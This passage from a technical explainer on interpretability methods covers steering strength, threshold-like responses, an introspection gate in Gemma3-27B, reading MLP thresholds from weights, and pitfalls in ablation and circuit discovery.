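They then used the basins to choose the strength of steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Their vector pushed Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese. For each token, they chose the strength that placed the activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was still not Chinese:

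| Choice of strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Aimed at the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming at the basin worked better than the tuned fixed strength in both cases, but it closed only about 9% of the gap to the best possible strength on Wikipedia text and 37% on other text. The basins therefore help predict the effect of a given strength, but they leave much of the variation between tokens unexplained.

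### Curves that imitate or hide a threshold

A plot of output probability against intervention strength can be S-shaped even if the network contains no threshold. Probabilities flatten near 0 and 1, so a logit difference that changes linearly with intervention strength can produce this shape.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified language model whose logits change linearly with steering strength, the total probability of the words associated with the target concept rises in an S-shape as the strength increases. They also tested real models, sampling 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and having another model judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, though some deviated where the output became mostly punctuation.

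The probability of a single word can also rise and then fall without any gate opening and closing. Suppose three words have logits of 4, 3α and 5α − 6, where α is the steering strength. The probability of the second word is 0.02 at a strength of 0, 0.79 at 2 and 0.12 at 4. Its logit overtakes the first word's and is later overtaken by the third's, although each logit is constant or changes linearly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this kind of rise and fall across eleven models.

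For these reasons, a sweep should measure the logit difference rather than a probability. KL divergence from the clean output is also misleading at low strengths, because it starts at its minimum of zero. If the logits change linearly, the divergence at first grows with the square of the strength, so reducing a small intervention to a tenth of its strength reduces the divergence to about a hundredth. This can look like a plateau around the clean run.

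Very strong interventions also flatten the response curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, if a steering vector is added at every position of a transformer, the logits approach fixed values as the strength grows, whatever the prompt. The vector eventually dominates the residual stream, and normalisation removes any further increase in its size. A flat curve at high strengths may therefore mean that the intervention has overwhelmed the prompt, not that it has saturated a particular mechanism. To help tell these apart, a researcher can mark on the plot the range of values the component takes on real prompts, and check whether different prompts still give different outputs at the highest strengths.

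Averaging over prompts has the opposite effect and can hide a threshold. Suppose a third of the clean prompts activate three inputs of the example unit, a third activate four and a third activate all five. If the sweep scales all the inputs towards zero, the unit switches off at strengths of 0.17, 0.375 and 0.5 respectively. The average output falls in three smaller steps, although the unit makes one sharp step on every prompt. If the thresholds were spread evenly over the whole range of strengths, the average would fall in a straight line.

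Ahmad and colleagues based the proportional law on lines fitted to averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, but steps at different strengths on different pairs could produce the same averages. Fitting each pair separately would show whether its response is proportional or stepped, if the individual measurements are precise enough. Janiak and colleagues handled this problem by finding the steepest slope of each pair's curve before taking the median, which preserves a jump wherever it occurs.

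A researcher who knows the inputs can also plot the output against their sum instead of against the strength of the intervention. In the example, the steps for all the prompts then line up at 2.5.

### Why hysteresis needs a loop

Some switches turn on at one level and off at another. A thermostat set to 19 degrees may start the heating at 18.5 and stop it at 19.5. At 19 degrees, the heating can be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

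A sweep over single forward passes can't show hysteresis, in which the threshold depends on whether the strength is rising or falling. Each pass computes the output from the prompt and the intervention alone, so raising the strength from 0 to 1 and lowering it again gives the same output at each value, apart from rounding errors. Two different thresholds in such a sweep would point to a mistake in the code, such as an intervention left active from the previous run.

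A model that receives its own output as input can carry a state from one step to the next. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied such a feedback loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. At each step, the model reads a fixed prompt followed by an average of token embeddings (the input vectors that represent tokens), weighted by the probabilities from its previous prediction. The loop settles into repeating text or behaves chaotically, depending on the steering strength and the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.

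Jones mapped part of this range from several starting states. Some sweeps also started each run from the final state of a neighbouring run. At 9,675 of 49,152 combinations of steering strength and temperature (about 20%), the loop could reach either of two families of repeating text, depending on its starting state. A sweep that carries the state from one run to the next can therefore show hysteresis, where the loop stays in one family as the strength rises and in the other as it falls, giving different outputs at the same strength.

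Ordinary text generation is also a feedback loop, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, although the growing context makes it a different system from the one Jones studied. An intervention's effect can therefore continue after the intervention stops. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct into a refusal basin at only the first token of its answer to "Why is the sky blue?". The model refused, and its later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. An experimenter who varies the strength during generation should therefore restart from the same prompt for each strength, unless the purpose is to test for hysteresis.

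## Tracing a gate in a language model, a worked case

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a search for a gate in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. When experimenters add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, the model sometimes reports noticing it. The search shows that a researcher can miss a lot by changing components one at a time and looking only at the final answer.

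### The task and its default answer

To make the vector for "bread", the experimenters take the layer-37 activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They multiply the result by 4 and add it to the residual stream at layer 37. In the prompt, they tell the model that a researcher injects a thought on half the trials, and ask whether it detects one. A second language model judges whether the reply claims a detection.

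Across 500 concepts with 100 trials each, the model reported 38.2% of the injections, and it never reported one when there was no injection. It detected 55 of the concepts, including garlic, at least 90% of the time, but never detected 63 others, including mirrors.

Since there were no false alarms, "No" is the model's default answer, and an injection has to overcome it. Adding a "bread" vector should make the word "bread" more likely, but it is not obvious why it would make "Yes" more likely. The base model, the version before assistant training, has no such default. It claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one.

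### From layers to features

The experimenters found little evidence that attention contributes to detection. For each of the 50 heads with the largest gradient scores, they trained probes to distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones before and after the head added its output. Adding the output changed probe accuracy by an average of −0.1 percentage points. Unlike probing, ablation intervenes on the model, and ablating whole attention layers one at a time also had little effect on detection.

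These null results don't exclude a group of heads that matters jointly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". For most heads, restoring the uninjected output of that head alone hardly changed accuracy. But in Gemma-3-12B, restoring 32 heads that an algorithm selected jointly raised "none" answers on injected trials from 23.8% to 80.7%. The selected sets clearly outperformed random sets only once they contained between 16 and 32 heads. The task is different and the model is smaller, but the result shows how testing heads one at a time could fail on such a behaviour.

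The MLP layers gave a clearer result in Gemma3-27B. The experimenters replaced one MLP layer's output at a time with its average from uninjected runs. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into an uninjected one.

To look inside the layers, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP layer with many learned features. The transcoders came from Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released for all sizes of Gemma 3. The experimenters scored each feature by its direct push on the answer:

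score = (feature's output direction · direction that favours "Yes" over "No") × feature's activation

They took the 200 features with the most negative scores as candidate gates. The top-ranked one, feature 9959 in layer 45, is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

### Restoring a gate is different from removing it

On 100 concepts, ablating the candidate gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This looks backwards at first. The gates push towards "No", so removing them should make "Yes" more likely. The explanation is in the formula for the intervention:

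change added to the MLP output = (target activation − current activation) × feature's output direction

For an ablation, the paper sets the target to the feature's activation on an uninjected run, where the gates are typically most active. Its "ablation" therefore turns the gates back up. With invented numbers:

| Intervention on the injected run | Gate's activation | Expected effect on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
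| None | 2,000 | none |
| Restore the uninjected value | 4,000 | less likely |
| Set to zero | 0 | more likely |

The paper used the second intervention, noising, because the injected run shows the behaviour. It concludes that the gates are causally necessary. More precisely, most detections require the gates to be suppressed, not active. Setting the gates to zero on an uninjected run would test whether their activity produces the default "No".

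The experimenters also tried denoising, by inserting the gates' values from injected runs into uninjected runs. This produced detection claims on at most 25.1% of trials, a little under two thirds of the rate with a real injection. Suppressing the gates is therefore partially sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Some drop in detection was to be expected, because the restored features were chosen for their push towards "No". But this kind of selection doesn't guarantee an effect, since the 200 features with the strongest push towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference in either direction.

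Restoring the gates also left much of the information about the concept intact. When the experimenters started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates restored. This is consistent with a gate that blocks the report of an injected thought more than it blocks information about the concept.

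Zou and colleagues tested for gating more directly by changing two groups of heads separately and together. Their "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a position, and their "router heads", one or two in a later layer, affect which position it reports. The table shows how often the model named any position in an uninjected run after they inserted outputs from injected runs. The last row applies the four-point calculation from the section on interactions:

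| Heads with injected outputs | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both groups | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Interaction | 10.6 points | 0.5 points | 21.4 points |

In Gemma, the router heads increase reports only when the gate heads have their injected outputs, as one would expect of a gate. In Llama, the two effects add, so "gate" is a less convincing description there. The selection method may also make an interaction more likely to appear, because the algorithm chose these gate heads while the router heads were already pointed at the injected position.

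### Why the gate is most active without an injection

Feature 9959 is most active when no concept vector is injected. Its activation falls whether the experimenters add or subtract the vector, so a plot of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

A single feature that responds to a weighted sum of the residual stream can't produce this shape. If adding a vector lowers the sum, subtracting it raises the sum. Earlier features must first turn both changes into suppression. A minimal version needs two of them, where s is the injection strength:

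- p = ReLU(s)
- n = ReLU(−s)
- gate = ReLU(4 − p − n)

The gate is 4 at a strength of 0, 2 at ±2, and 0 at ±4. At a strength of 2, setting p back to its uninjected value of 0 returns the gate to 4. At −2, the same intervention leaves the gate at 2, because n is what suppresses it.

A real model has to deal with injections in many directions. The experimenters therefore looked for features whose activity increases with injection strength and correlates with detection and with naming the concept, and whose output suppresses the gate. They found about 441,000 of these "evidence carriers". Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts, including features for interjections in informal text.

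Normalisation could also contribute to the upside-down V, since adding a long vector in any direction makes normalisation shrink everything else in the stream, including whatever keeps the gate active. But vector length alone probably doesn't explain the reports. In Zou and colleagues' task, random vectors of the same relative length produced no more position reports than no injection did, apart from a difference of 0.04 percentage points in Qwen.

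### Measuring at the gate as well as at the answer

Restoring the top-ranked evidence carriers to their uninjected values reduced detection only modestly. Restoring all 441,000 lowered it from 38.6% to 13.8%, an average of about 0.00006 percentage points per carrier. At that rate, restoring a thousand carriers would change detection by about 0.06 points, which is too small to see with 1,000 replies per condition and a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

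The effect is much easier to see at the gate, feature 9959. For six concepts, restoring all the carriers roughly doubled the gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Restoring only the top 5% increased it substantially, while restoring features with weak connections to the gate left it near its starting value. The comparison between the two experiments is inexact because they ranked the carriers differently, so their top-ranked groups are not the same.

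For example, the model never reported the injection of the concept "monuments", so restoring the carriers couldn't lower detection any further, but restoring them still raised the gate's activation. A researcher who measured only the model's answer would have concluded that the carriers did nothing for this concept.

The same approach works on the five-input unit. Noising one input barely changes the output, but each input has an effect of exactly 1 on the sum of the inputs, and these effects are additive. The researcher needs to know where the sum is computed. The gate's output alone may not be enough, since a fully suppressed gate can stay at zero while its combined input changes. Feature 9959 still had an activation of about 2,000 under injection, so its output could rise or fall.

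A change at the gate also doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on that change. The experiments separately showed that the carriers affect the gates and that the gates affect the answer. To test the whole chain, a researcher could restore the carriers while holding the gates at their injected values. If detection stayed near 39%, the carriers would be working through the gates. If it still fell towards 14%, they would be affecting detection by another route.

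The carriers probably do more than control the gates. Restoring them lowered the rate of naming the concept after a forced "Yes" from 57.7% to 38.3%, a larger drop than restoring the gates caused.

The paper also used a form of integrated gradients, which averages over injection strengths from zero to the full value. For the concept "bread", this method again identified feature 9959 as important to the circuit. It also gave attention layers 39 and 61 high scores for several concepts, although ablating attention layers one at a time had shown little effect. The role of attention remains unclear, according to the paper.

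### What the case doesn't establish

The experiments don't show that the gate has a sharp threshold. In the paper's strength sweep, the experimenters moved the injected vector from the average undetected concept towards the average detected one. The share of replies claiming a detection followed an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at 1.15 times the distance between the two averages. But that share can follow an S-shaped curve even if the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" changes linearly. A better test would set the gates to several values on the same prompt and plot the logit difference. A sudden change would point to a threshold after the gates.

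The activation of feature 9959 is also a weak predictor of which concepts the model will detect. Its correlation with detection is −0.228, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

A "Yes" may not mean that the model detected anything. *Introspection or entropy?* found that injecting a concept into open models also raises the score of "Yes" on unrelated questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues against the simplest version of this explanation, in which some vectors happen to point towards "Yes". If that were the only cause, reversing a vector should favour "No". Yet for 23.3% of pairs of readily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection whichever was subtracted from the other.

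This result doesn't rule out a disturbance that weakens "No" answers in general, and suppressing a gate like feature 9959 might have that effect. Restoring the same gates during unrelated yes-or-no questions would help settle this.

Zou and colleagues' task avoids this problem because the model has to pick the right position out of ten, and a general push towards "Yes" can't help it do that. Gemma-3-12B named the correct position on 66% of injected trials, but the concepts were chosen because the model located them well. The task also doesn't need a language model to act as judge, or transcoders, whose features may not exactly match the model's computation.

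### Reading a threshold from the weights

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) calculates the thresholds of individual MLP neurons without ablation. The paper calls these neurons gates, whether or not they block anything else.

A neuron multiplies the normalised residual stream x by its weights w and adds a bias b. The stream can be split into its average over ordinary text, x̄, and the current token's deviation from that average, d:

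neuron's total input = w·x + b = (w·x̄ + b) + w·d

The bracketed part is the resting term. If it is −1.25, the total input becomes positive only when the current token contributes more than 1.25, so the threshold is −(w·x̄ + b). Calculating it requires the weights and an average over some text.

The five-input unit has a total input of 10m − 25 when m inputs are on. If one input is on in the average case, the resting term is −15, and another 1.5 inputs would bring the unit to its threshold. On the clean run, all five inputs are on and the total is 25. Removing two inputs leaves 5, and removing three leaves −5. A researcher can therefore tell from the weights, without testing any combinations, that switching the unit off requires removing three inputs.

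In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, Tuomi found a median resting term of −1.250 at layer 10. Almost all of it came from the average stream, which contributed −1.226, compared with −0.022 from the bias. Estimating the typical threshold from the bias alone would make it more than 50 times too small. The average stream contributed more than the bias for over 99.9% of neurons at each of the four middle layers that Tuomi reported.

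To test whether this average really holds the neurons off, Tuomi scaled the part of the residual stream that points in its direction. At layer 10, about 1% of neuron activations were above 0.5 before the intervention. The table shows how that share changed, and how far the model's predictions moved:

| Part along the average direction | Change in share above 0.5 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | +8.6 points | 0.519 |
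| Halved | +2.3 points | 0.040 |
| Increased by half | −0.7 points | 0.018 |
| Doubled | −0.9 points | 0.060 |
| Same amount removed along a random direction | +0.15 points | 0.022 |

Removing the average direction made strong activations about nine times as common. Doubling it had a smaller effect because most neurons were already off.

Normalisation doesn't explain the result. When Tuomi moved the removed part onto a random direction, which kept the stream at about the same length, the share rose by 7.8 points. Moving it onto the very similar average direction of layer 18 raised the share by only 0.3 points.

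An unusual prompt can also lower the barrier. When the prompt was a single repeated token, normalisation in Phi-2 shrank the average component at layer 24 from 7.1 to 1.0. The share of positions at which neurons were active rose from 8.7% to 79.1%. Adding a few tokens of ordinary text reversed most of this rise.

Every attention and MLP layer in Phi-2 adds a small amount along the average direction. Zero ablation removes this kind of constant offset, while mean ablation preserves it. Later layers can rebuild the direction after it is removed at one layer. Removing it at layer 6 alone gave a KL divergence of 1.43, but removing it at every measured layer from 6 onwards gave 4.38.

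Ranking neurons by their resting term closely matches ranking them by how often they are active, with a correlation of about 0.95. This is weak evidence, much weaker than the scaling experiment, because a neuron with a higher average input will naturally be above zero more often. Tuomi shuffled the resting terms among the neurons, recalculated how often each would be active, and still got correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

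The pattern appeared in six of eight other models, though it was much weaker in TinyLlama than in GPT-2 medium. The two exceptions were OPT models, in which a bias in the normalisation step cancels the average stream's contribution. Researchers therefore need to include every constant term when calculating a threshold.

They also need an average that suits the question. In Phi-2, the average direction for code and the average direction for prose had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to 0.84. For a gate like feature 9959, an average over uninjected versions of the detection prompt would be more informative than one over ordinary text, because the default "No" is a response to that prompt. The calculated threshold would show how much suppression turns the feature off, but not whether the model's answer changes sharply at that point.

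## Judging a negative result and a claimed circuit

Researchers usually conclude from ablation and patching either that a component doesn't matter or that a set of components is the circuit for a behaviour. Either conclusion can be wrong even if the experiment ran as intended.

### Five other reasons for a null result

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may be irrelevant on those prompts. There are at least five other possible reasons, and each predicts something that a researcher can check:

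| Possible reason | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention failed | Compare the input to the next layer before and after | It hasn't changed |
| The measure is at its limit, or tracks something else | Ablate a component already known to matter | That has no effect either |
| The component feeds a saturated unit | Measure the unit's total input, or ablate other inputs as well | The total moves while the output doesn't, or an effect appears once enough inputs are off |
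| A backup takes over | Freeze later components at their original outputs and repeat the ablation | An effect appears |
| The component is a gate that the prompts never activate | Set it to an active value | The behaviour changes |

The first two checks should be done before the other three, which can't be trusted if the intervention or the measure doesn't work. A researcher can check for saturation in the five-input unit by looking at the sum. Noising a real input lowers it, but noising an unconnected component doesn't.

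It also helps to report the smallest effect a test could have found. For one of their null results, Makou and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Testing more prompts would lower that limit but wouldn't help with a saturated unit, where the effect of a single input really is close to zero.

### Fifty attention heads in a single-cell model

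Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, removed up to 50 of the 324 attention heads in a version of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Biologists have used the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. To test this, Kendiukhov used 280 experiments that each turned down one gene in human leukaemia cells. For each one, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with the targeted gene and calculated the AUC, the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that didn't. The intact model scored 0.704.

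Kendiukhov then ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, and removed either the top-ranked heads or random ones:

| Heads removed | Fall in AUC, top-ranked heads | Fall in AUC, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant drop, while removing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the top-ranked heads matter less than random ones and that the signal is spread redundantly across the network. The random results are too erratic to support the first conclusion, because removing 50 random heads did less damage than removing either 10 random heads or the top 50.

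Kendiukhov also checked whether six interventions had changed the model's internal states. All six had, with maximum cosine distances from the original states of 0.023 to 0.190 (0 means the same direction, 1 means perpendicular). But the check did not cover the removal of 50 heads, since the six interventions either made heads attend equally to every gene or set MLP outputs to zero. The head removal is still unlikely to have failed completely, because the same code lowered the score when it removed 20 random heads.

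The checks also cast doubt on the AUC as a measure. Flattening the attention of the ten top-ranked heads changed the model's output logits 23 times as much as flattening that of ten random heads. The top-ranked heads therefore affect the model's output, but the AUC is calculated from attention weights, not from that output. Very simple information can also produce a high AUC. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, gives 0.88.

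Some of the other null results may follow from how the score works. Removing all the heads in layer 14 left the AUC exactly unchanged, as did removing the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 15. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the score comes from that layer's attention, removing anything after that step cannot change it.

A poor measure is therefore the main alternative explanation. Saturation and backups also remain possible, since Kendiukhov didn't freeze later components or search for combinations that matter jointly. The gate may also have been inactive, because the ablations used only cells in which no gene had been turned down. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no decisive positive control shows the procedure can recover known regulation.

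The same paper has more direct evidence of interactions in scGPT, another model of gene activity. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the sum of the components' separate effects differed from the total effect by more than sampling error would explain.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, many other circuits may pass them too. XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, has several equivalent formulas, including (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) and (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can establish which formula a trained network uses, and where in the network it does so.

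Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible subnetwork, and 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, the researchers looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. They found 536 labellings per subnetwork on average, or about 45,500 in total.

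They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas. For each formula, they searched for groups of neurons whose values, when swapped between inputs, had exactly the effect the formula predicted. They succeeded for both formulas and found 159 different placements in total.

Repeating the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one explanation in the first search. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

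These networks have so little behaviour to explain that we would expect many explanations to fit. But the problem also appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Makou and colleagues found something similar in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each copying prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The five conditions were four word-frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on each model with three independent samples of words per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

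The circuits differed only slightly between frequency bands, although they looked specialised by frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Drawing new words from the same band changed the circuit far more than switching bands did.

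To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions to the edges shared by all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in the condition the edges came from and by 73.3 points in the others. Edges that looked specific to rare words, for example, helped with common words almost as much.

They also ran a positive control, which the single-cell study lacked. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of these models. Their procedure then detected the difference. This makes their null result more convincing, although it doesn't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

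### Finding interchangeable inputs

A threshold unit with interchangeable inputs would produce the same pattern. Any three of the five-input unit's inputs are enough to reach its threshold, so ACDC can return any of ten circuits. Two of these circuits share 40% of their combined inputs on average, and no input appears in all ten. It would be wrong to read them as ten mechanisms, or to pick one as the true circuit.

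Repeating the search helps, but how a researcher combines the results matters. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In their largest model, edges shared by all five conditions gave only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy, while edges shared by at least three closed at least 99% of the gap. But if a unit needs any two of its five inputs, each input appears in only 40% of searches with random orders, so a majority vote over many searches would discard all five.

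The researcher can avoid this by keeping every input that any search finds. For the three-of-five unit, three searches with random orders find all five inputs 69% of the time, and six searches find them 98% of the time. The combined list will also include edges that a search kept by accident, so each edge needs a test. The researcher can turn on two known inputs in the corrupted run and then add the candidate. The output rises from 0.007 to 0.993 only if the candidate is a real input.

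### Patching through a pathway the model doesn't use

A patch can also make an unused part of the network look important. This can happen when a researcher patches only a subspace, meaning one or more directions within a component's activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do add b to the output, but b is 0 on both prompts. Neither number explains why the model behaves differently on the two prompts. Now suppose the researcher patches the direction in which a and b increase together. This sets a + b to its clean value of 1 and keeps a − b at its corrupted value of −1, which gives a = 0 and b = 1:

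| Patch into the corrupted run | a | b | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b only | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b, with a − b unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last patch works by turning a difference in a, which doesn't affect the model's output, into a change in b, which never varies on these prompts. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 as a kind of "interpretability illusion". It is a particular risk for methods such as distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions that behave like a variable in a proposed algorithm. Gradient descent selects directions for producing the desired output, whether or not the model normally uses them.

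Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments was that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is control, since patching a + b in the example does change the output. But the argument doesn't support the claim that b carries the information on ordinary prompts.

Patching the whole activation is a useful check, and here it has no effect. This isn't conclusive, because a component the model uses could have two parts whose effects cancel. A more direct check is to split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they ignore, then patch only the part they use. If the original patch's effect disappears, as it does when only b is patched, that effect depended on the ignored part.

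Thresholds also make it easy to overestimate what a single input can do. Injecting an unnaturally high value into one input can turn on the five-input unit. This shows that the input is connected to the unit, but not that it can turn the unit on by itself in normal use.

### Benchmarks with known thresholds

Nobody knows the complete circuit for most behaviours of a language model, so researchers also test their methods on networks whose circuits they do know. A method that misses known components there has a clear fault. But a good score is evidence only about the kinds of mechanism in the benchmark, and many compiled networks have almost no interactions between components.

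Single-input noising would get a perfect score on a benchmark with only AND gates, although it finds none of the inputs to a unit that stays on when any one of them is removed. Simulations can have a similar bias. In Kendiukhov's synthetic data, scores that average a component's effect over many combinations correlated with the true ranking at 0.789, compared with 0.412 for single-component scores. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the simulation builds in the paper's theoretical assumptions, so this result mainly confirms that the framework is consistent.

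A benchmark for threshold mechanisms could work as follows:

1. Write units that need k of n inputs directly into a network's weights. Two neurons are enough, as in the committee example: ReLU(m − k + 1) − ReLU(m − k), where m is the number of inputs that are on. Vary k, n and the number of inputs that the clean prompt turns on.
2. Add decoys that are active on the same prompts but have no connection to the unit. Also add ordinary sums without a threshold, and gates that few prompts activate.
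3. Give the search method the network and the prompts, but not k, n or the locations of the inputs.
4. Score the share of real inputs that the method finds, the share of reported inputs that are real, and whether it gets k right. Report the scores separately for each k and each number of active inputs.

Faithfulness shouldn't replace these scores, because a faithful circuit can omit real inputs. The "at least three of five" unit should also be written into the weights rather than learned through training, because knowing the function a network has learned isn't enough to know how the network computes it, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. A harder version of the benchmark could insert the units into a trained language model, where they would have to work alongside normalisation, backups and other computations.

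### Grouping heads that are active together

In a model without planted units, a researcher can at least check a method's proposals by ablation. Xu did this for the method mentioned earlier for choosing a primary set, which groups heads that tend to be active together. It might find the inputs to a saturated unit because it doesn't rely on each head's individual effect.

The table compares the damage from removing each group with the average for five random sets. Loss here is the negative log-probability of the right token, so an increase means worse predictions:

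| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change, random sets | Change in the right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic copying | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic copying | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, prompts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
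| OLMoE, other prompts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

The clearest success is OLMo on natural text, where removing the group also cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. With only five random sets of heads for comparison, another random set would do more damage than any of the five about one time in six, so the size of the difference matters more than the ranking.

Pythia's result on natural text depends on the measure. Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main indicator and attributes the small change in loss to later layers compensating for the missing heads. But if that logit falls by 3.00 while the loss rises by only 0.05, the logits of competing tokens must have fallen by nearly as much, and a shift common to all tokens doesn't affect the model's predictions. The drop in accuracy, from 27.9% to 21.1%, is better evidence that this group of heads matters.

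The method failed in OLMoE, the model with specialised sub-networks. On natural text, the first grouping was almost unrelated to the heads' known roles. Xu then divided the prompts into four sets by the sub-networks they used, and one set gave a much better match than any of ten random divisions. But removing the resulting group improved the loss. The right token's logit fell on the prompts used to find the group, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, but the logits of competing tokens must have fallen further.

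A successful group ablation doesn't show that every head in the group is part of the circuit. Removing any group that includes at least three of the five-input unit's inputs turns the unit off, however many unrelated heads the group also contains. Removing a group with only two of the inputs would leave the unit on, although both are real inputs.

Xu also used group ablation to check whether a head's attention pattern reveals its function during training. After 1,000 training steps, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token barely did so, but removing them already lowered accuracy. In Pythia 1B after 512 steps, the heads that attend to the previous token already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no damage. Xu calls this second case form without function, but the null result could also mean that other heads were doing the same job.
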